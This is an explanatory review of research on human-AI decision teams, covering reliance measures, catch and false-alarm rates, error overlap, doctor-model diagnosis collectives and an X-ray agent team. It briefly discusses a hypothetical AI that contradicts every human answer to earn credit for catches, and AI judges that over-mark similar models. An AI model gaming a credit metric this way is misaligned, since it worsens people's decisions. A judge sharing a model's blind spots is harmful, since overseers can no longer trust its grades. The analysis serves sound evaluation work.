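People working with the AI scored higher than either did alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. Participants who always agreed with the AI would have scored 84%, so to reach 89% they had to overrule it on at least one review in 20 on average. The improvement over people alone was about 20% on the law school questions but 2% on the book reviews. Few book reviews were difficult for people but classified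 correctly by the AI, so it could correct few of their errors.

Adding explanations did not improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, people who also saw the most influential words scored 88%, not significantly different from the 89% scored without them. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, highlighting the case for the AI's answer improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there. Explanations written by one of the researchers did no better than the AI's.

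The researchers also tried showing people the argument for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but did not become significantly more accurate overall.

In AutoAnalysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over the human (p = 0.002), possibly because people accept explained answers more readily. If the AI is stronger than the person, following it more often moves the team's score closer to the AI's, but cannot raise it above the AI's. In the formula above, t rises, and accuracy rises with it even if people are no better at spotting errors.

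The researchers chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so the results don't show how often that happens in practice. A hospital, for example, can't select its patients this way. The tasks also needed no specialist training, and Bansal and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions.

### Groups of doctors and language models

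Diagnosis was the subject of a larger study, in which no doctor saw an AI's answer. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online training platform for 2,133 written cases. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses in order. A computer program then matched different names for the same disease and combined the lists:

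Score of a diagnosis = sum of (weight of each source ÷ rank that source gave it)

Suppose a doctor and a model each have a weight of 1. The doctor lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the model lists the clot first and heart failure second. The clot scores 1 from the model and 0.5 from the doctor, for a total of 1.5. Pneumonia scores 1 and heart failure 0.5, so the clot comes first on the combined list. In the study, each model had its own weight, based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and all physicians shared a single weight.

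Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five models combined beat 85% of physicians. But adding a single physician improved the accuracy of every model and of all five combined. Adding the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, also usually improved the physicians' results slightly. A group of physicians generally gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

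The groups did well because physicians and models failed on different cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those. This implies that a physician could supply a diagnosis the model lacked in about 10% of all cases for the best model and 20% for the worst. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models named it in 31% to 51% of those.

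When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were also less likely than two models to rank the same wrong diagnosis first. The study's medical vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another while correct ones coincide. The Max Planck Society's summary of the study, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, describes the errors as cancelling each other out and says the advantage applies particularly to questions with many possible answers, as opposed to yes-or-no decisions.

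The combining rule avoided two problems that arise when a doctor consults an AI directly. Neither side could copy the other, and the weights were based on measured accuracy rather than anyone's confidence. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who read the AI's analysis and made the final decision did not outperform the AI alone.

The gains would probably be smaller today, because physicians added least to the best model in the study and current models are much stronger than those of 2024. Zöller and colleagues also regard their results as an upper bound for clinical practice, since the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones. The study formed its groups by combining stored answers, so no physician saw a combined list or had to decide whether to follow it.

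## How can the AI be credited for the human errors it catches?

A team's score shows whether people decided better with an AI, but not how many errors the AI corrected or caused. If accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the AI may have corrected five errors in every hundred cases and caused none, or corrected fifteen and caused ten. To credit the AI, a researcher needs to know the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the person's final decision, and the correct answer for each case.

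### Catches and false alarms

An AI can correct someone only where their first answer is wrong. A catch is a case in which the AI has the right answer there, and the catch rate shows how often that happens:

Catch rate = catches ÷ cases in which the human's first answer is wrong

False alarms, in which the AI contradicts a right first answer, have a rate of their own:

False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ cases in which the human's first answer is right

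What the AI's answers do to the result depends on the person. An accepted catch is one after which the person switches to the AI's right answer. A harmful switch is a false alarm that leads the person to give up a right answer. If people always either keep their first answer or take the AI's, a wrong answer can become right only through an accepted catch, and a right answer can become wrong only through a harmful switch. Therefore

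Team accuracy = first human accuracy + accepted catches − harmful switches

with every term a share of all cases. Accepted catches minus harmful switches is the net gain. With p for the accuracy of the first answers, its two parts are

Accepted catches = (1 − p) × catch rate × share of catches accepted

Harmful switches = p × false-alarm rate × share of false alarms accepted

The net gain can be disappointing because the AI is rarely right when people are wrong, or because people reject its correct answers in those cases. Developers can fix a low catch rate by improving the AI, but if people reject most catches, presenting the AI's answers better will help much more than improving the AI.

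The formula for team accuracy leaves out cases in which people reach an answer that neither they nor the AI had at first. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which studies teams made up entirely of AI models, uses a simpler count that includes such cases by comparing the answers before and after the models combine their work. "Positive impact" is the number of wrong answers that became right, and "negative impact" is the number of right answers that became wrong. Positive impact minus negative impact equals the change in the number of correct answers. But this count doesn't distinguish an error the AI caught from one the person noticed on a second look.

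### Two AIs with the same users

Suppose the 70% accurate human from the copying model answers 1,000 yes-or-no cases, getting 700 right and 300 wrong at first. One AI answers independently and is right 80% of the time. The other copies the human's first answer in half the cases. With either AI, the human accepts 60% of the catches and 30% of the false alarms.

| | Independent AI | Half-copying AI |
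|---|---|---|
| Catches | 240 | 120 |
| False alarms | 140 | 70 |
| Accepted catches | 144 | 72 |
| Harmful switches | 42 | 21 |
| Net gain in right answers | 102 | 51 |
| Team accuracy | 80.2% | 75.1% |
| Agreement with final answers | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| AI's accuracy alone | 80% | 75% |

Copying halves the AI's catch rate, from 80% to 40%, and its false-alarm rate, from 20% to 10%. Its net gain also halves, and the team makes 51 more mistakes, though users might welcome an AI that interrupts them less often with bad advice. Final agreement is almost ten points higher with the AI that copies, because more of its answers match the human's first answers.

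Testing for complementarity would not reveal the problem either, because both teams narrowly beat their more accurate member. The team with the independent AI scores 80.2% against 80%, and the team with the half-copying AI scores 75.1% against 75%. The second team still passes because copying lowers the AI's own accuracy as well as the team's, which lowers the score the team has to beat.

The same results look different with the AI's accuracy as the starting point. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, divide right decisions into those in which the person follows right advice and those in which the person overrides wrong advice. It follows from their definitions that

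Team accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

With the independent AI, people correctly override 98 false alarms and wrongly override 96 catches, so they add two right answers to the 800 the AI would have given alone. The AI adds 102 to the 700 that people would have given alone. Both figures describe the same 802 right answers, so anyone reporting one side's contribution has to say what the team is being compared with. In a hospital where doctors must make the decision, the comparison is with doctors alone, so the AI contributes 102 right answers.

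Schoeffer and colleagues study decisions in which the AI's recommendation is on the screen from the start, as it often is in practice. They also warn that people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it, so asking for a first answer could change the result. Their method doesn't need a first answer, because researchers can see when someone overrides the AI without it. But when a doctor follows a correct recommendation, nobody can tell whether the AI corrected an error or the doctor would have made the same decision without it.

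### Measures of how people handle disagreement

The best-known measures of how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the AI could correct the person, and relative self-reliance (RSR) those in which it could mislead them:

RAIR = accepted catches ÷ all catches

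RSR = false alarms after which the person stays with the right answer ÷ all false alarms

Both ratios require a first answer from the person and leave out every case in which that answer matched the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if the person and the AI agree from the start and the person keeps that answer, nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

He and colleagues used both ratios in their logic experiment, together with a single figure that summarises them:

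Accuracy after initial disagreement = right final answers among the disagreements ÷ all disagreements

These measures have become common. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, and five used accuracy after initial disagreement.

In the example above, RAIR is 0.6 and RSR is 0.7 for both AIs. Accuracy after initial disagreement is also the same, at 63.7%, because people end up right on 242 of 380 disagreements with the independent AI and on 121 of 190 with the half-copying one. All three measures are proportions of the disagreements. Copying turns half of the disagreements into matches, which the measures exclude, and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged. RAIR and RSR correctly show that people handle conflicting advice equally well with either AI, but they don't measure how many chances people get to correct an error, and the half-copying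 AI gave them 120 fewer. If the AI copied every answer, it would catch no errors, and RAIR would be zero divided by zero.

Dividing by all cases does not necessarily solve this. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes an alternative by Cabitza and colleagues that uses odds. Its measure of automation bias divides the odds of a harmful switch by the odds that a person correctly rejects a false alarm, both calculated over all cases. For the two AIs in the example, the measure is 0.40 and 0.42. Copying halves the number of both harmful switches and correct rejections, so the ratio of their odds barely changes.

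RAIR and RSR are also easy to misread separately. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad and switches on a random 30% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 0.3 and an RSR of about 0.7. The RSR is high only because this person rarely switches. Random switching always makes RAIR and RSR add up to about 1, so only the amount above 1 is a sign that people can tell catches from false alarms. In the earlier example, the sum is 1.3.

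Schemmer and colleagues introduced the measures in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was normally right on 86% of such reviews, but the researchers chose equal numbers of reviews that it got right and wrong. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
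|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| False alarms accepted (100% − RSR) | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People without explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (28.1% of false alarms) as when it was right (29.6% of catches), and their accuracy fell slightly after they saw its answers. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless take this group's RSR of 71.9% as a sign that its members could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. People who saw explanations accepted about eight points more of the catches than of the false alarms, and their accuracy rose by 2.5 points. The increase in RAIR was only just significant (p = 0.05), so the evidence that explanations helped people choose is modest.

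*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis, partly because it combines how often people follow the AI with how well they tell cases apart. The paper calculates the loss from each separately.

An intervention can change how often people follow the AI without making them better at judging when to follow it. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people practise finding faults in an AI's answers and explanations to help them learn when to trust it. In their experiment with 234 people, participants relied on the AI less after the training, but not more appropriately. Casolin and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation with 274 participants and found that none improved reliance compared with advice without explanations. Explanations that included examples seemed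 to make the AI easier to understand, yet people who saw them followed more of its wrong advice.

### An AI that always contradicts the human

If an AI gets credit for every human error it catches, the easiest way to earn credit is to disagree with every answer. An AI that always gives the opposite of the person's first answer would catch all 300 errors in the example, 60 more than the independent AI. It would also raise 700 false alarms. If people still accepted 60% of the catches and 30% of the false alarms, they would correct 180 errors and make 210 new ones, and team accuracy would fall from 70% to 67%.

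The catch rate is 100%, but so is the false-alarm rate. RAIR and RSR are still 0.6 and 0.7. Accuracy after initial disagreement is higher than with the independent AI, at 67.0% compared with 63.7%, because the disagreements now include all 700 cases that people initially got right, and people keep most of those answers. The team as a whole is 13 points less accurate, so anyone who compared AIs by accuracy after initial disagreement would choose the one that makes decisions worse.

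Real users would probably notice that the AI never agreed with them and would start to ignore it. Team accuracy would then return to 70%, and the AI would contribute nothing. But an AI that objects too often can do damage well before anyone gives up on it. Contradictions raise accuracy only if

Catches ÷ (catches + false alarms) > f ÷ (c + f)

where c is the share of catches that people accept and f is the share of false alarms they accept. At 60% and 30%, more than a third of the contradictions must be catches. For the independent AI and the half-copying AI, the share is 63%. For the AI that always objects it is 30%, just below the threshold. People who accept catches and false alarms equally often need an AI that is right in more than half of its contradictions.

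Even the net gain treats all errors as equally serious and all checks as free. A fuller account of an AI's value would be

Net value = accepted catches × harm each one prevents − harmful switches × harm each one causes − contradictions × cost of checking one

If checking a contradiction takes three minutes, the independent AI requires 19 hours of checking for 102 additional right answers, or about 11 minutes for each. The AI that always objects requires 50 hours and leaves the team with 30 fewer right answers than it had at the start. The independent AI produces 144 accepted catches and 42 harmful switches, so even if checking took no time, it would do more harm than good if the average harmful switch were more than 3.4 times as bad as the average error it corrects. That could happen if most of the catches saved patients an unnecessary test while most of the harmful switches caused a doctor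 to miss a tumour.

A report on an AI's catches should therefore also include its false alarms, how serious the errors are and how long the checks take. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which describes an AI that looks for mistakes in published AI research papers, comes close to this. In 60 randomly chosen papers the AI flagged 316 possible mistakes, and researchers who examined each one confirmed 263 (83.2%). They judged only 86 of the 263 to be substantive, so someone looking only for substantive mistakes would have to read between three and four flags, on average, to find one. The AI also tried to identify the substantive mistakes itself and picked 76, of which 62 were among the researchers' 86. Reading only those 76 would save a lot of time but miss 24 substantive mistakes.

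The AI's confirmed flags show how many mistakes it caught, but not what share of the total, because nobody knows how many it missed. To estimate that share, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in papers, and the AI detected 60% of them. It found 67% of those in mathematics and formulas but only 54% of those in cross-references. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a simulation to examine the cost of reviewing an AI's flags for errors in payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The simulation assumes that 80% of the flags point to real errors, so an AI that detects more errors also raises more false flags. For every 100 errors the AI could in principle detect, raising its detection rate from 60% to 100% increases the number of flags from 75 to 125 and the number of false flags among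 them from 15 to 25.

The simulation also separates finding an error from fixing it. In the main scenario, the AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, so flagging leads to the correction of only 64% of detectable errors. One version combines AI flags with ordinary reviews of the unflagged cases. In that version, a reviewer mishandling a real flag is worse than the AI missing the error. A flagged case gets no further review, so a mishandled error remains, while an error the AI missed may still be caught in an ordinary review.

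### Who caught what in an X-ray experiment

Much of the work people now do with AI isn't divided into separate cases, each with a first and a final answer. A scientist and a group of AI agents may exchange hundreds of messages over a day, and an error in one message may surface much later, in a plot or a line of code. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) shows how one might assign credit in such work.

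One scientist and a team of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code mapped how tiny rods had arranged themselves in a thin film, using intense X-rays from a synchrotron at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A lead agent divided up the work, and four specialised agents ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results. The three sessions totalled more than 50 active hours, and the researchers kept every message.

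Afterwards, AI models read the transcripts and listed each correction, meaning a message that showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. For each correction, they traced who had introduced the error, who first caught it and who fixed it. There were 392 corrections, and the models could identify who had introduced the error in 356 of them:

| Error introduced by | Errors | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the agent that introduced it | Caught by another agent |
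|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 21 | 2 | – | 19 |
| An agent | 335 | 53 | 127 | 155 |

The scientist's errors were mostly slips, such as the wrong data folder and a number, used to locate a feature in the X-ray pattern, that was off by a factor of ten. The lead agent noticed both. Agents tended to find errors in code, files and logs, while the scientist often found them by looking at the results. In the third session, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent had confirmed that setting, but the scientist saw on a map that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the measurement positions then found and corrected the fault in its code.

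A simple count of the catches in the log can also be misleading. In the third session, the lead agent caught 69 errors, more than anyone else, but it had introduced 37 of them itself. Catching its own errors was useful but only undid damage it had caused, so its contribution to correcting others was 32 catches. The scientist caught 26 errors in that session, all introduced by agents. Similarly, the scientist introduced few errors partly because the agents did most of the work. Less than 1% of the tokens in the transcripts came from the scientist.

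Catching an error and fixing it were usually separate contributions. The scientist made only one recorded fix in all three sessions, and 59–68% of corrections, depending on the session, involved at least two participants. A log that credited only whoever changed the code would have left out nearly all of the scientist's catches. The errors also varied in seriousness. In 32–41% of corrections, nothing needed fixing because someone had only misread a result or made a mistaken claim about a setting.

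The labels are uncertain mainly because AI models assigned them. Luthra and colleagues had two OpenAI models check every correction, and the models confirmed 84% and 79% of the full chains of who introduced, caught and fixed the error. A human annotator confirmed 18 of a sample of 21. Counting only the chains that both models accepted barely changed the share involving several participants. The data come from one scientist at one instrument, so another team could divide the work quite differently.

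The log's tables count corrections but not objections to things that were right, so they provide no equivalent of the false-alarm rate. The log also contains only errors that somebody noticed, so although the agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors, their true catch rate could be well below 90%. If the scientist made another 20 mistakes that nobody noticed, the agents caught 19 of 41, which is fewer than half.

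## How much does the AI know that the human does not?

An AI can improve a person's decision only to the extent that it has information or abilities the person lacks. The catch rate, which is the share of a person's errors on which the AI has the right answer, measures part of this advantage. Researchers have also measured how much a team could improve on its better member, how much the person's and the AI's errors overlap, and how much a perfectly rational user would gain from the AI's answer.

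### Potential and realised gains

Hemmer and colleagues measure a team's complementarity potential by the errors of its more accurate member, because a perfect team would make none. In their example of 25 decisions, the AI is more accurate and makes 13 errors, so the complementarity potential is 13. The human gets eight of those 13 decisions right, and these eight are the inherent potential, which equals a perfect chooser's gain over the better judge. The collaborative potential is the remaining five, which both get wrong.

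The realised effect is what the team gains over its better member. The team in the example makes nine errors, four fewer than the AI. It adopts the human's right answer in three of the eight cases and solves three of the five that both had got wrong, but it gets two wrong that the AI had got right. Hemmer and colleagues subtract these two errors from the collaborative part, so the realised effect is 3 + (3 − 2) = 4.

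They trace the potential to two sources, different information and different abilities. For example, a radiologist may know a patient's history while the software has only the scan. Or both may have the same scan, but one is better at spotting faint patterns.

To test the first source, the researchers had 101 people estimate the prices of 15 houses. The AI had data on each house's location, size and number of rooms. Some participants saw only this data, while others also saw a photo. To test the second source, the researchers had 144 people identify objects in 15 distorted images. Some worked with an ordinary AI and others with a "complementary" one, which the researchers had trained to do well on images people find hard. In both experiments, participants answered before and after seeing the AI's answer.

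| | Houses, no photo | Houses, photo | Images, ordinary AI | Images, complementary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, human alone | $251,282 | $200,510 | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Average error, AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Average error, team | $160,095 | $148,009 | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 | 6.4 points | 24.8 points |
| Share of it realised | 34% | 45% | 58% | 89% |
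| Realised collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 | −1.8 points | −9.9 points |
| Total gain over the AI | $2,985 | $15,071 | 1.9 points | 12.1 points |

The photos raised the inherent potential by 44%, and only the participants who had them beat the AI by a significant margin. In the image experiment, the two AIs were equally accurate, but people made far better decisions with the complementary one. The averages imply that people's first answers matched the ordinary AI's on at least 63% of the images and the complementary AI's on at most 48%, so choosing the AI that agreed with people more would have led to worse decisions.

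The researchers, however, picked 15 images on which the two AIs scored equally but failed in different places. On the full test set, the complementary AI was wrong more often than the ordinary one (33.8% against 26.7%). The experiment therefore shows how people use a complementary AI, but not how much complementarity this kind of training produces.

The collaborative effect includes every case that the AI got right and the team got wrong, so its negative value in all four groups doesn't show that working together made people worse. With the complementary AI, these cases account for at least two thirds of the team's remaining errors, presumably because people kept a wrong first answer. The collaborative potential is a generous estimate because it treats every case that both got wrong as solvable, even if the evidence doesn't settle the answer.

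### Overlapping errors

Researchers can measure how much errors overlap without having anyone use the AI, by testing the person and the AI separately on the same cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did this to find out whether image-recognition networks work the way human vision does. They counted how often both were right or both wrong, and compared this with the share expected from accuracy alone:

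Expected overlap = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

Here p and q are again the two accuracies. The formula is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right, rather than to the answers themselves. Error consistency is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both fail on exactly the same cases. The difference between observed and expected overlap is twice the excess joint error.

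Consistency between people and the networks of the time was close to zero on line drawings and on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with each other, even though the networks' designs differed. A person would have been more useful than a second network of similar accuracy for correcting a network's mistakes on such images.

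*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* objects that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as an overlap. Its own measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts only identical answers. For questions with m options,

Expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) ÷ (m − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

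The two hospitals from the beginning, each with 90 matching diagnoses out of 100, show how the measures differ. The last column shows a version of hospital B with four possible diagnoses, where the doctor and the model give the same wrong diagnosis for only ten of the 30 patients they both misdiagnose.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital B, four diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 88 | 60 | 60 |
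| Both wrong, same answer | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Error consistency | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| CAPA | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Doctor's errors the model could correct | 5 of 7 | 5 of 35 | 5 of 35 |

Raw agreement is the same in hospitals A and B, but error consistency is more than three times as high in B. On yes-or-no questions, CAPA gives the same result as error consistency. With four possible diagnoses, CAPA is lower because the doctor and the model give different wrong diagnoses for 20 patients. Neither measure shows how many errors the model could correct. That number is five in both hospitals, so a report should also include the counts.

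CAPA can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. For each question, the researchers multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. If one model puts 51% on A and 49% on B, and the other does the reverse, their overlap is 0.50, although their top answers differ. Researchers can enter 100% for the chosen option when a person gives only an answer. Oddly, two identical models that always put 50% on each of two options get a CAPA of 0, as if they had nothing in common.

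Both measures require independent answers to the same cases and enough reference answers to calculate accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues add that neither party should be perfect or just guessing. If a doctor and a model make only three errors each, there is very little evidence about whether their errors overlap. CAPA also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. If one wrong diagnosis is especially tempting, two independent judges will often both choose it, and CAPA will be above zero.

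In the paper that introduced CAPA, nine language models marked other models' free-text answers to exam-style questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. These judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them on CAPA, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge that shares a model's misconceptions will mark some of its mistakes as correct. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

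### What an ideal user would gain

An AI that always contradicts the human has a ceiling of 100% but tells the human nothing. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. They imagine an ideal user who knows how often each combination of human and AI answers goes with each correct answer, and who always makes the best decision on that basis. Then

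Value added by the AI = ideal user's score with both answers − ideal user's score with the human's answer alone

The table applies this to a human who is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases, assuming that "yes" and "no" are equally common and equally hard. It scores the ideal user on accuracy and on squared error, which is the squared distance between the probability the user states and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Guo and colleagues prefer squared error because users then score best by stating their true belief.

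| AI | Ceiling | Value added, accuracy | Value added, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 80% accurate | 94% | 10 points | 0.067 |
| The same AI, copying half the time | 82% | 5 points | 0.026 |
| Copies every answer | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicts every answer | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 85% | 0 | 0 |

With the independent AI, the ideal user follows the AI whenever the two disagree, because the AI is right in 63% of those cases. That gives 80% accuracy, well short of the 94% ceiling. The two answers alone don't show who is right in a particular case, so doing better requires more information, such as the AI's confidence or details of the case.

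How much the human's answer adds to this AI's also depends on the score. It doesn't improve accuracy, because the ideal user follows the AI every time. But it lowers squared error by 0.017, because the user can be 90% sure the AI is right when the two agree and only 63% sure when they don't.

Researchers estimate the value from real data by training one program to predict the correct answer from the human's answer and another to predict it from the human's and the AI's answers, then comparing the programs' scores on new cases. The estimate varies with the prediction method. On one set of chest X-ray data, three methods gave estimates of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the value of the available information.

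In another analysis of X-ray data, Guo and colleagues found that each of five AI models captured at least 20% of the available information value that the radiologists' reports had missed. The reports also added information beyond what each model provided. But the researchers reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so they may have credited the AI with some things that the radiologists had written down.

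Guo and colleagues tested whether a higher value leads to better decisions. They had 421 people estimate house prices before and after seeing an estimate from one of two AIs. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six facts, with noise added to reduce its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs had nearly the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5% of the price, but the researchers estimated that the first could reduce people's errors by 4.6 percentage points and the second by only 2.0.

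People's errors fell by 6.2 points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second, not a significant difference (p = 0.56). The first AI was clearly more helpful (6.9 points against 5.3) only when the display highlighted the facts that gave the AI information people lacked. Without any explanation, the second AI helped slightly more. The measure estimates what people could gain, which only partly predicts what they will gain. The actual reductions also exceeded the estimated maximum, perhaps because the estimates start from someone who makes ideal use of people's first guesses, while the experiment started from the guesses themselves.

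*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, uses a similar ideal user to judge whether an experiment could have shown complementarity. This user sees the case and both answers, and picks one of the two. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the ideal user scored only marginally better than the AI alone, so no way of presenting the AI's answers could have helped much. The law school questions used by Bansal and colleagues left considerable room for improvement. Participants missed most of that improvement because they followed the AI on the wrong questions, and following it too often overall accounted for little of the loss.

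The ideal user's score is easy to overstate. If every case in the data is unique, calculating the score from those same data gives the ideal user the correct answer to each one, so the score reaches its maximum. The paper's main results use this generous calculation, but its conclusions also held under a stricter one that groups similar cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers users who are not ideal. In one of its examples, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If the two judge independently, a second flag raises it to 83.1%, which may be enough to start treatment. But if the AI re-reads the doctor's evidence and always reaches the same verdict, the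 probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who still treats the AI's flag as independent will think the probability is 83.1%, even though the patient probably doesn't have the disease.

Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and the radiologists described by Moehring made this mistake. For squared error and some related scores, Amin and colleagues prove that

Improvement from AI help = value of the AI's extra information − penalty for misusing it

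AI help does harm when the penalty is larger than the value. To show when this happens, they model the person and the AI as each holding some facts about an unknown number, such as a house's price. Each fact is an equally reliable but imprecise estimate. The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's facts that the person already has:

λ = shared facts ÷ AI's facts

Suppose the expected squared error is 1 before anyone has any facts, and n different facts reduce it to 1 ÷ (1 + n). Someone who ignores the overlap gives the shared facts double weight. If the person has h facts, the AI has a, and they share s, the model gives

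Error with AI help = 1 ÷ T + 2s ÷ T², where T = 1 + h + a

In the table, the person has nine facts and already knows three quarters of what the AI knows, so λ is 0.75.

| AI's facts | New to the person | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.102 | 0.091 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.093 | 0.083 |
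| 12 | 3 | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

The AI with four facts makes the person's performance slightly worse, even though one of those facts is new to the person. The new fact improves the result by 0.009, but counting the other three twice worsens it by 0.011. With eight facts, the AI has enough new information to outweigh the double counting, and the team does better than either member alone. With 12, the AI would do better alone, because the person's double counting now only adds error.

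In this model, AI help always reduces error if at least half of the AI's facts are new to the person. Otherwise it does so only if

a > (1 + h) × (2λ − 1)

which here means more than five facts. If λ exceeds ½ + h ÷ (2 × (1 + h)), or 0.95 in this case, the team can never beat both members. The model therefore predicts harm when a weak AI advises an expert who has already seen most of its evidence. For a given number of facts on each side, each additional shared fact raises the error of someone who ignores the overlap. It also brings the person's and the AI's own estimates closer together, so the pairs that agree most closely tend to make the least accurate joint decisions.

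Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a person's help. This conclusion holds only if people never learn to allow for the overlap. Someone who fully allowed for it would never do worse with the AI than the AI does alone, as the last column shows.

Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap in a given field stays roughly constant as AI improves, because a better AI picks up facts that humans know and facts they don't in the same proportions. This assumes that the AI draws its facts at random from a fixed pool, but a new sensor or data source would change the pool. Applying the model also requires knowing which evidence the human and the AI each used, and this can't be determined from their final answers alone. They leave measuring the overlap to future work, so a hospital can't yet use these thresholds to predict whether its software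 will help.

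## Why do teams capture so little of what their disagreements offer?

When a person and an AI disagree, their answers alone don't show who is right. Without other information, the team of the 70% accurate human and the independent 80% accurate AI does best by always using the AI's answer. This makes the team right 80% of the time, although at least one member is right 94% of the time. To capture any of the other 14 points, a team needs some sign of who is right in a given case, and most methods use confidence.

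### Ways of choosing

The simplest rule for settling a disagreement is to follow whichever side is more confident. This requires a confidence score from both sides, and equal scores have to correspond to equal accuracy. If a doctor who is 90% sure is right 70% of the time, and a model with 80% confidence is right 85% of the time, the rule will favour the doctor even though the model is more likely to be right.

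With a confidence threshold, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is above a set level, and a person decides the rest. This saves work because nobody has to review the cases on which the AI is confident. But someone must set the threshold using cases with known answers, and the rule doesn't account for whether the person is likely to do better than the AI.

Learning to defer adds that comparison. Developers train an AI both to answer and to recognise when it should hand the case to a person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule that would be best if all the probabilities were known:

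Hand over if P(person is right, given the case) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right, given the case)

Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer on each of two scans. Radiologists are right on 85% of scans like the first and 60% of scans like the second, so a radiologist should decide the first and the model should decide the second. A confidence threshold would treat both scans the same way. To tell such scans apart, developers need many past cases that include both a reference answer and the expert's own answer.

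### A theorem about fixed rules

Such data are expensive. But Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that it is never entirely safe to rely instead on a rule fixed in advance, such as following the more confident party.

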